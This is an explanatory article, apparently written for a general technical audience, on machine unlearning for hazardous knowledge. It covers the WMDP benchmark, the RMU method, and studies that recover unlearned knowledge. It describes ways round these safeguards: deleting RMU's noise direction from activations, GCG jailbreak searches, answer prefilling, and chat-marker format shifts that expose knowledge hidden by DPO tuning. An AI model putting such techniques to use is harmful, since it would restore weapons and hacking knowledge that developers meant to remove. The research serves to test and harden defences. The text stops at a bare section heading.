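# Recovering hazardous knowledge from unlearned and safety-tuned language models

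## What unlearning is meant to do and how hazardous knowledge is measured

Machine unlearning means editing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain knowledge. Computer scientists first worked on it so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data. In 2024 a consortium around the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, proposed using it to strip large language models of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Later that year researchers at ETH Zurich and Princeton recovered most of that knowledge from the edited models, in some cases after retraining them on ten unrelated examples. Whether unlearning deletes knowledge or only hides it matters a good deal to developers who want to publish a model for anyone to download.

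### How a language model stores what it learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers set by training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the training procedure for neural networks in general. The weights start random. The training program feeds in an item of data, uses a "loss function" to measure how far the model's prediction is from the right answer, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. For a language model, the right answer is the next token of a real document.

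Language models are pretrained on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei et al., 2024) describes removing all dangerous material from a collection that size as nearly impossible. Later work on filtering training data has tested that judgement. Any dangerous material that remains shapes the model's weights along with the rest of the text. Nobody can identify weights that hold only one particular fact, so engineers cannot delete a fact from a model as they would delete a row from a database.

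A finished model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the intermediate results it computes on the way from prompt to prediction, change with the text. The model computes them in layers, one after another. The residual stream connects these layers. It holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads the list and adds its own result to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token. Anything an early layer adds to the stream therefore reaches all the later layers, and one of the main unlearning methods works by adding noise in this way.

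Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further in the same way on a comparatively small set of examples. Safety tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and it does not try to delete what the model has learned. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways around these refusals. Some are cleverly worded prompts. Others require access to the model's internals, either to run an automated search for text that defeats the refusal or to switch off the activations that produce it. A jailbroken model can give a dangerous answer because the knowledge is still in its weights. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge so that jailbreaks cannot elicit it.

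### From deletion requests to hazardous knowledge

Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) recount in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that machine learning researchers often read this right as covering models trained on the data as well as the data itself, although lawyers have not settled the point. Scrapping a whole model because one person out of many thousands asked for deletion would be drastic. Training a new one without that person's records would satisfy the request, but few companies would pay to do this for every request. Unlearning began as a search for a less expensive way to get the same result as retraining.

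Bourtoule and colleagues turned that aim into a definition. Suppose a company either trains a model on a dataset $D$ alone, or trains it on $D$ and one user's data $d_u$ together and then unlearns $d_u$. Because training involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples, each procedure yields a probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning succeeds if the two distributions are identical, so that nobody could tell from the finished model whether it had ever been trained on the user's data.

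The definition concerns how a model is trained more than its final weights. Two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, and runs on different data can in principle produce the same weights, so inspecting a single model proves little about which data it was trained on. Bourtoule and colleagues met their own standard by retraining, but with less computation. They split the data into parts, trained a separate small model on each, and combined the models' predictions by vote. When asked to delete a record, they retrained only the model whose training data included it. On a simple dataset of purchases, this was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch.

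Hardly any of this carries over to large language models. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, point out that even partial retraining costs too much at a scale of billions of weights, and that nobody can split up the training data of a model that already exists. Most methods for language models fine-tune the finished model instead, using two collections of text. The forget set stands for what the model should lose and the retain set for what it should keep. One of the simplest recipes minimizes

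$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}},$$

where each $L$ is the ordinary training loss, the measure of how badly the model predicts that set of texts. The minus sign turns learning on its head: fine-tuning now pushes the model to predict the forget set worse while still predicting the retain set well.

Reversing the sign of the training update starts a new course of training from the model's current state and leaves most of its internal representations as they were. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to the middle of 2026, concludes that this is not the same as running the original training backwards. The method also targets something narrower than knowledge. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) observes that many methods lower the probability of particular answers in the forget set, whereas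 the knowledge behind an answer could produce any number of other sentences.

Safety work also requires more than data deletion. A privacy request names specific records, but someone worried about weapons wants a model to lose an ability, and no list of documents corresponds exactly to an ability. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company can delete every record containing a phone number, retrain from scratch, and still have a model that produces the number, because the model has learned how phone numbers look in general. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in chemistry and cybersecurity, where a model may reconstruct a dangerous procedure from harmless knowledge it kept. For this reason, they consider privacy the most workable application of unlearning. Widening the forget set to cover every route to a dangerous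 procedure would also remove useful science, because much of the knowledge involved has good uses.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose a developer wants a model that has learned English and Korean to lose its Korean. The result might be suppression, where the model no longer produces or follows Korean in ordinary use, but its weights still contain the vocabulary and grammar, and a small disturbance may bring the language back. Or it might be removal, where the weights contain no Korean and the model can regain it only by being taught again from Korean texts. Someone who typed in Korean sentences and read the replies could not tell which had happened.

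In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this case. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one, the "oracle", on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until the two models' outputs nearly matched. The bilingual model's outputs now showed about as little Korean ability as those of the oracle, which had never been trained on Korean. As a control, they trained a third, randomly initialized model to copy the oracle in the same way.

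All three then received the same short course of training on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned the language far faster than the oracle and the control, which learned it at about the same rate. Both copies had imitated the same teacher equally well, so the difference must come from what was in the weights before the copying began. A second version of the experiment, with addition and subtraction to keep and multiplication and division to lose, gave the same result. These are tiny models and clearly separated subjects, and "matching" here means matching on the texts that the team used. Even so, the result shows that an unlearning method could pass every test based on asking questions and still leave the knowledge in place. This explains why safety researchers want more than matching outputs, and why later work has looked for a stricter, formal test of removal.

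*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research on what happens inside a model during unlearning, which found that fine-tuning tends to take a shortcut, activating previously dormant weights that suppress the original knowledge but leave it in place. Shankar and colleagues allow for a middle stage between suppression and removal, in which the internal traces of a subject weaken without vanishing. For removal, they use the retraining standard, equivalence to a model trained without the forget set, which none of the methods in their survey meets.

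How much this matters depends on what kind of access people have to the model. Someone with black-box access, such as a customer of a commercial chatbot, can only send prompts and read the answers. The company can watch for abuse, filter requests and fix the model when someone finds a weakness. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression good enough there against casual attempts, though a determined attacker who searches systematically for a working prompt may still succeed. White-box access means being able to inspect and change the weights and activations. Once a developer publishes the weights, everyone has this access and the developer cannot take it back. Any user with some data and a suitable computer can then do the kind of fine-tuning that revived the Korean. Shankar and colleagues therefore hold that suppression is enough for copyrighted text, where the harm lies in the model reciting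 it, but that hazardous knowledge must actually be removed.

### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers need to measure a model's hazardous knowledge to tell whether the model has lost it, but a public exam on weapons-making would itself be hazardous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offers a way around this problem with a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The Center for AI Safety built the test with the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and researchers at about twenty other institutions, at a cost of more than $200,000.

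WMDP measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. The team sorted knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, dangerous specifics that nobody should publish, and a band in between. The questions come from the middle band, which covers precursors, close neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. The team assumed that a model without this adjacent knowledge would mostly lack the dangerous knowledge too. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions that the attacker would encounter along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team removed whatever a specialist flagged as sensitive, had two further experts screen each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on American export controls before publication.

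| Subject | Questions in the released set | What they cover, broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | History of biological weapons, research on pathogens, laboratory methods |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | The stages of an attack, from gathering information to keeping control of a machine |
| Chemistry | 408 | Obtaining, making, handling and deploying dangerous compounds |

That makes 3,668 questions. One version of the paper gives the total as 4,157, and a breakdown by topic in an appendix still adds up to that figure, with 1,520, 2,225 and 412 questions for the three subjects. Chemistry plays little part in what follows, because Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only for measurement. They doubted that unlearning chemistry would be worth the damage to a model's general abilities.

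Every question has four options, A to D. The scoring program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the four letters as the next token and counts the most probable letter as its answer. Łucki and colleagues adopted this method so that refusals could not hide a model's knowledge, as they could if the program graded written answers. A model without the relevant knowledge will score about 25%.

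Li and colleagues say that a low WMDP score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to be of much help to an attacker. They do not take a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, since the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Critics have since questioned what low scores show as well. WMDP has nevertheless become a standard dataset for this kind of unlearning, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes.

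Unlearning can bring a model's WMDP accuracy down to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, by damaging its general abilities. Researchers therefore also test the model on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 academic and professional subjects. A good unlearning method should lower WMDP accuracy towards 25% and leave MMLU accuracy about where it was. Some MMLU subjects, such as virology and computer security, are closely related to the forget set, so lower scores in them can show that a method has removed knowledge it should have kept, even when the overall average barely changes.

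### Recovery share

A test of unlearning takes an edited model, does something to it (a new kind of prompt, a little fine-tuning, a change to its activations) and runs WMDP again. The raw accuracy afterwards is hard to interpret without knowing where the model started and how far unlearning had brought it down. Recovery share puts the three numbers together:

$$\text{recovery share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after the test} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

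If a model scores 65% on the biology questions before unlearning, 30% after it, and 58% after a recovery test, the test has recovered 28 of the 35 lost points, a recovery share of 80%. A share of zero means that the test recovered nothing, and a share of 100% means that it undid the unlearning completely. The share can slightly exceed 100% if the model ends up scoring a little higher than it did before unlearning.

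A high share counts as evidence of suppression only if the model did not learn the answers during the test. If a model could answer virology questions after being fine-tuned on a virology textbook, that would not show whether the knowledge was in its weights beforehand. Much of the experimental design is meant to rule out this kind of learning.

The recovery share is also less reliable when unlearning had little knowledge to remove. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model that both Li and colleagues and the ETH Zurich team used, originally scored 63.7% on biology and 44.0% on cybersecurity in the WMDP paper. Unlearning that reduced it to guessing would lower its score by 39 points in biology and 19 in cybersecurity, so a random change of one point affects the recovery share about twice as much in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues found their cybersecurity results more volatile for this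 reason and based their main comparison on biology.

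## The claim under test: RMU and what it does inside a model

Alongside WMDP, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Most later recovery tests have used it as a target, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used methods. Li and colleagues claimed that unlearning in general would leave even a jailbroken model without the knowledge an attacker needs. Their own experiments support a narrower claim. Within months, two other researchers undid much of RMU's effect by deleting one direction per subject from a model's activations.

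### How RMU works

RMU ignores a model's answers during training and works on its activations at one fairly early layer. The training program keeps two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the program edits the other. When the edited copy reads hazardous text, the program pushes its activations at the chosen layer towards a fixed list of random numbers. When it reads harmless text, the program holds its activations close to those of the frozen copy. Łucki and colleagues write the two terms as

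$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

and the program minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$.

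Here $x$ is a text from the forget set or the retain set, $t$ is one of its tokens, and $L_x$ is its number of tokens. $M_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations that the edited model, with weights $\theta$, computes for that token at the chosen layer, and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the frozen model's list for the same token. The double bars with the small 2s give the squared distance between two lists, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the texts in the set. The program draws the unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ at random before training and keeps it fixed. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of retaining relative to forgetting.

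The forget term is the distance between the model's activations and $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$. Training minimizes this distance, so the term stops pushing the activations once they reach $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$. The simpler method of putting a minus sign on the training loss has no such limit, and the loss can keep growing until the model is wrecked.

The target is the same for every token of every hazardous text, so questions about two different viruses end up with nearly the same activations. *Forget What Comes Next* describes this as a collapse to a single point. The later layers read those activations from the residual stream and have little information left to distinguish the questions.

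The size of the target also matters. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations from an early layer. Models like these rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, so when one component is very large, the rescaling makes the others very small.

Li and colleagues designed the first version of RMU, called CUT, to make the model behave like a novice in the hazardous subject. They subtracted "expert" activations from "novice" ones and steered the model along the resulting direction. Further tests showed that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that the novice direction contributed nothing. They replaced that direction with a random vector of the same size, got the same performance from a simpler method, and renamed it RMU.

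*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one representing truthfulness. The edited models still unlearned and also did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. So the choice of direction can change a model's other behaviour even if forgetting does not depend on it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) points out that a model's normal activations vary in magnitude with the layer and the input, while the target's size, $c$, stays fixed. Adaptive RMU, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), therefore sets the target's size according to how large the original model's activations were on the same text.

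RMU also takes little compute. Li and colleagues found that they could compute the loss at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it. The rest of the network, including every layer after the scrambled one, keeps its original weights.

### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from the scientific papers the question writers had used, and the cybersecurity forget set from passages on GitHub. They never trained on the WMDP questions, because they wanted a method that could remove a whole field of knowledge after training on a limited sample of it. They applied RMU to three open-weight chat models. The table gives percent accuracy for two of them, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B.

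| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
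| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Both models scored close to chance on the hazardous questions and lost one or two points on MMLU overall. Mixtral-8x7B, the third model, did much the same. Three older unlearning methods did far worse on Zephyr. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, reduced accuracy there only to 43.8% and lowered the model's MMLU score by seven points. Two of the three also cut Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, which grades conversation, from 7.33 to 1.00 and 1.43, while RMU left it at 7.10.

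The results are worse in the virology and computer security rows. These MMLU questions cover introductory material that a student or network administrator should be able to ask about, yet both models dropped to chance in virology. Part of the cause is the retain set. Li and colleagues had prepared harmless biology and computing texts for it, but RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets had little in common, since otherwise the model relearned from the retain set what it was losing from the forget set. They used general Wikipedia articles instead, so nothing in training showed which parts of virology to keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also attributes the damage to the way RMU pushes activations without regard to which features matter for the hazardous text, and proposes weighting the push by each feature's importance.

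The same problem appears when the unlearned subject is harmless. Li and colleagues tried RMU on three groups of MMLU subjects, using textbooks as forget sets. Unlearning law lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the law questions from 56.7% to 27.8%, but it also lowered accuracy on jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Unlearning economics was more selective, lowering accuracy from 60.2% to 27.3% on the target subjects but only from 45.6% to 41.2% on econometrics.

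Li and colleagues had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, so they could partly check whether unlearning had also removed more dangerous knowledge. Zephyr's accuracy on these questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports WMDP as a proxy, although the private questions were also multiple-choice and were written through the same process.

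### Evidence that the knowledge was gone

A model might encode an answer that it doesn't give. To look for such hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues used linear probes, which are small classifiers that take weighted sums of a model's activations. The probes were trained to pick the right option from an unlearned model's activations. Half of the biology and cybersecurity questions were used for training and the other half for testing. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that RMU does more than superficially mask the information.

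The experiment doesn't fully support that claim. A probe reads activations, and RMU had scrambled those at an early layer. If the later layers never receive a usable version of the question, they can't compute the answer, and a probe will find nothing in them even if their weights still hold the knowledge. The result shows only that the answer is absent from the activations while the scrambling is active.

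The other robustness test used GCG, an automated search for jailbreaks. GCG appends a string of tokens to a prompt and repeatedly replaces tokens in that string to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase. The test used two questions that the original Yi-34B refused to answer, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. GCG succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a powerful graphics processor.

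Two prompts are a small sample, and Li and colleagues present the test as qualitative. Łucki and colleagues also found a reason why GCG would fail here whether or not the model still had the knowledge. They gave an RMU model a hazardous question and the beginning of a correct answer, and it continued with nonsense for openings of various lengths. An ordinary safety-tuned model often gives a full answer when prompted this way, because it refuses mainly at the start of a reply. GCG exploits the same weakness by optimizing for a cooperative opening. Against RMU, even a perfect opening doesn't help while the noise remains in the activations, so Łucki and colleagues warn that standard GCG can make noise-based unlearning look more robust than it is.

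Li and colleagues were less sure than their claims about jailbreaks suggest. They wrote that because RMU edits only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### The attacker Li and colleagues had in mind

In the threat model (the description of what an attacker can do), a company keeps its model's weights private and sells access to the model. Customers have black-box access and may also be able to fine-tune the model through the company's interface. If a customer fine-tunes hazardous knowledge back into the model, the company can run unlearning again on the customized version before deploying it. Customers with a legitimate need, such as virologists and security professionals, could apply for access to the original model, subject to checks on their identity and intended use.

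Suppression may be good enough for such a company, but not for one that publishes its model's weights. Li and colleagues thought that unlearning before release would stop people from misusing an unmodified open-weight model, but that an attacker could trivially put the information back.

They also ran the experiment, applying unlearning to Mistral-7B, Zephyr's base model, and then fine-tuning it on the cybersecurity forget set until the training loss stopped falling. Its WMDP cybersecurity accuracy recovered. They reported that the method could not prevent this and did not reduce the risk from open-weight models. The experiment dates from the first release, when the method was still CUT, but they drew the same conclusion about RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) later attributed the weakness to RMU making its changes largely along the main directions in which activations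 vary, where further training easily reverses them.

Because the forget set consists of hazardous text, the model may have relearned the material from it. To rule that out, a researcher has to restore the knowledge without supplying any of it.

### Clearing the junk from the residual stream

Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai investigated RMU informally over a few days in July 2024. They used two publicly available models: the original Zephyr-7B and the version that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU. They first ran a few hazardous prompts through both and compared the activations at the last token. The activations were nearly the same up to the layer that RMU targets and very different from there on. The unlearned model's activations also became much larger at that layer. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that on hazardous prompts RMU adds a large "junk" vector to the residual stream, which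 later layers cannot process properly, and that otherwise it does very little.

If so, removing the junk should bring the model back. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations over a set of hazardous prompts, which gave an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ of the junk direction, scaled to length 1. Then they ran the unlearned model again and deleted that direction from its activations throughout the network:

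$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

The product $\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ measures how much of the activation list $\mathbf{h}$ lies along the junk direction. Subtracting that much of $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ from $\mathbf{h}$ removes that part and leaves the rest unchanged. They estimated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, and removed both at once. This technique, called orthogonalization, involves no training.

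The unlearned model again wrote coherent replies to hazardous prompts instead of gibberish, and its activations moved back towards those of the original model. On WMDP, the deletion recovered about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had removed in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues measured biology accuracy at 64.4% for the original model, 29.9% for the unlearned model and 54.2% after the deletion, which makes the recovery share about 70%.

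Most of the recovered accuracy must have come from knowledge still in the unlearned model's weights rather than from new learning. Computing the direction does require the original model, which still has the knowledge, but the result is a single vector per subject, used unchanged for every question. That vector could not contain the answers to more than a thousand different biology questions.

Some of the repaired model's coherent answers were still wrong. In one example, it fluently denied the existence of something that the original model had named correctly. Arditi and Chughtai therefore divide RMU's effect into a shallow part, the junk that anyone with access to the activations can remove, and a deep part, the accuracy that does not return once the junk is gone. The deep part is about 29% of the gap in biology and 55% in cybersecurity.

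Arditi and Chughtai had a hypothesis about the deep part. Each layer contains neurons that respond to particular patterns in the residual stream and write something back to it. RMU, as Li and colleagues implemented it, changes what the neurons write but not the patterns they respond to. Neurons that respond to hazardous text may have helped the model answer questions about it, and RMU may have made them write junk instead. Deleting the junk would not restore what they used to contribute. Arditi and Chughtai's preliminary tests of this hypothesis were inconclusive.

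Another possibility is that a single direction applied to every layer misses some of the junk because later layers transform it. Evidence from biology favours this explanation. Łucki and colleagues later recovered all of the lost biology accuracy by deleting a separate direction at each layer, so the remainder in that subject was probably suppressed as well. The 45% for cybersecurity is a rougher figure, as recovery shares in that subject generally are.

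One of RMU's authors welcomed the analysis and explained that the team had tried only probes and GCG because it had concentrated on the case of a company offering fine-tuning through its own interface. The author also wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning or was closer to a robust form of refusal, and suggested that "circuit breaking", the name of a newer method that extends RMU to other harms, might describe it better. The RMU team later pointed out in a comment that the original paper had already reported the weakness to fine-tuning.

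In the same exchange, one of the two investigators compared refusal to a classifier sitting in front of the model, which a jailbreak has to trick. RMU contains something very like one. Łucki and colleagues followed one hazardous question through an RMU model token by token. The activations looked normal until "vir", the first token of "virulence", in the middle of the question. There the noise switched on, and it stayed on for the rest of the prompt. From that token on, the activations at the last edited layer were nearly all alike, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means two lists point in exactly the same direction. The original model showed no such pattern.

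The trigger depends more on keywords than on intent. When Łucki and colleagues asked the model how to protect themselves from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then started misspelling words, and ended in meaningless repetition. They suspect a feedback loop in which each mildly suspicious word the model writes adds noise that garbles the next. Asking about viruses or pathogens had the same effect, although the model still discussed harmless subjects normally.

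## The ETH Zurich study: design and recovery by slight retraining

The fine-tuning test that Li and colleagues ran on their own method is hard to interpret because they describe its training data inconsistently. They name the cybersecurity retain corpus in the text but the forget set in a caption. Only recovery from the retain set would suggest that the knowledge had been in the weights all along.

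A larger study soon tested both kinds of text. Jakub Łucki, Florian Tramèr and Javier Rando of ETH Zurich and Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang and Peter Henderson of Princeton released it in September 2024. They presented it at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025. They asked whether unlearning differs fundamentally from safety tuning. If the techniques that break refusals also bring back unlearned knowledge, and do so about as easily, unlearning offers much less than its proponents hoped.

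### What counts as failure

Łucki and colleagues judge unlearning by what an attacker can get back. By their criterion, a method fails if there is at least one way to recover significant accuracy on the hazardous subject, either without changing the model's weights or by training the model on data that has little or no mutual information with that subject. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

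$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Suppose $Y$ is the answer key to a virology exam and $X$ is a text that a student reads beforehand. $H(Y)$ is the student's uncertainty about the answers before reading, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information between the text and the answers, which is large for a virology textbook and almost zero for a history of railways. So if a model's virology score jumps after training on railway history, the answers didn't come from that text.

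Under this criterion, one successful attack is enough to refute a method, but failed attacks cannot prove that it works, because a better attack might still succeed. The criterion sets no threshold for "significant" accuracy, and Łucki and colleagues did not calculate mutual information for their training data. Instead, they chose texts that should have had little to do with the hazardous material, based on how Li and colleagues had assembled them.

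Łucki and colleagues rejected the older standard, under which an unlearned model only has to behave like one that never saw the forget set, because matching behaviour is weak evidence about the weights. They therefore excluded ECO, even though it had the best published WMDP results. ECO detects prompts that look hazardous and corrupts them before they reach the model, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so Łucki and colleagues regard it as a safety filter.

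They also gave the attacker white-box access, which is more than RMU was designed to withstand. They justify this by arguing that white-box tests show whether knowledge is still in the weights, and that capable open-weight models make such access increasingly realistic. Some of their attacks change activations or prompts instead of weights, and these also use the original model from before unlearning. Fine-tuning needs only the unlearned model and some text.

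### DPO, the safety-tuned comparison

To compare unlearning with safety tuning, the team needed a safety-tuned model that covered the same subjects. They made one with DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had proposed it as a simpler way to teach a model which answers people prefer. Until then, developers typically trained a second model to predict those preferences and then used reinforcement learning to raise the first model's score. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Łucki and colleagues use a loss equivalent to

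$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"). $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The ratio $r$ of the first to the second measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer, with $r_w$ for the preferred answer and $r_l$ for the rejected one. $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

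Both ratios start at 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. Rafailov and colleagues worked out that each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. When they removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The loss does not measure what the model knows. If the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is a correct fact, the model can lower the loss by learning when to refuse.

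### NPO, unlearning by negative examples

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, turned DPO into an unlearning method by deleting the preferred answer. The forget set supplies only answers that the model should stop giving:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

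The loss shrinks as the model becomes less likely than it was originally to give the answer it is meant to forget. It does not depend on what the model answers instead.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to repair the simplest unlearning recipe, gradient ascent, which puts a minus sign on the ordinary training loss. Gradient ascent pushes just as hard on an answer that the model has already stopped giving as on one that it still gives. The model drifts further from its starting point with every step until it produces gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. NPO pushes in the same direction, but multiplies each push by a weight. Differentiating the loss gives that weight as

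$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

At the start, $r$ and $w$ are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, for example, an answer's weight falls to about 0.18 once its probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth. The loss can never go below zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weights stop shrinking and NPO becomes gradient ascent again. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

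They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark built from invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth of the data without ruining the model, while NPO gave reasonable results when removing half. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) still describes NPO in much the same way, as a stabilized gradient ascent.

Hazardous biology is a much broader topic to unlearn than a set of invented authors, and nobody had established how well NPO would work on it. When Łucki and colleagues applied plain NPO, their models quickly collapsed. They added a retain term, $-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{retain}}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, weighted by $\alpha$, which rewards the model for still answering harmless questions correctly. All their NPO results come from this version.

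### Building the three models

The RMU, NPO and DPO models all started from Zephyr-7B. For RMU, the team downloaded the version that Li and colleagues had published, a single model that had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity. They trained the NPO and DPO models themselves, with a separate model for each subject.

Both methods need questions with answers, and WMDP supplies only documents. The team therefore had an OpenAI model write four-option questions from the documents (GPT-4 according to the main text, the smaller GPT-4o mini according to an appendix). For biology, the model used the abstracts of scientific papers. The cybersecurity documents were mostly pages scraped from GitHub, which Łucki and colleagues describe as often of doubtful quality. They collected about 10,000 questions from each of the four sets, a forget set and a retain set for each subject.

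For a hazardous question, the rejected answer was the correct option and the preferred answer was one of 80 stock refusals. For a harmless question, the researchers swapped the two so that the model learned to answer. DPO used both kinds of pair. NPO used the correct answers to hazardous questions as its negative examples and the harmless questions for its retain term. Training with both methods also included ordinary conversations to protect the model's general abilities.

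So the NPO and DPO models were trained to avoid the same answers to the same hazardous questions, and the main difference is that the DPO model was also trained to give a different response instead. The rejected answer was always the correct option, so training lowered the probability of the correct letter. This probably explains how a model trained to refuse can score close to chance on a test that ignores refusals. An ordinary chat model that declines to discuss pathogens has not been trained against the correct answers in this way, so the DPO model is a fairer match for unlearning than an off-the-shelf safety-tuned model would be, but also a less typical example of safety tuning.

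During development, the team found by accident that DPO training can suppress knowledge in one prompt format while leaving much of it available in another. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A DPO model trained only on examples with these markers scored 28.7% on WMDP biology questions with the markers and 46.8% on the same questions without them. Another version, trained only on plain text, scored 26.2% on plain questions and 38.2% with the markers. The team then added the markers to a random half of the training examples, which lowered accuracy in both formats.

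The finished biology models had nearly equal WMDP scores, but their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen by different amounts. The original Zephyr scored 58.1% on MMLU, the RMU model 57.1%, the NPO model 52.1% and the DPO model 49.7%.

### Recovery from ten examples

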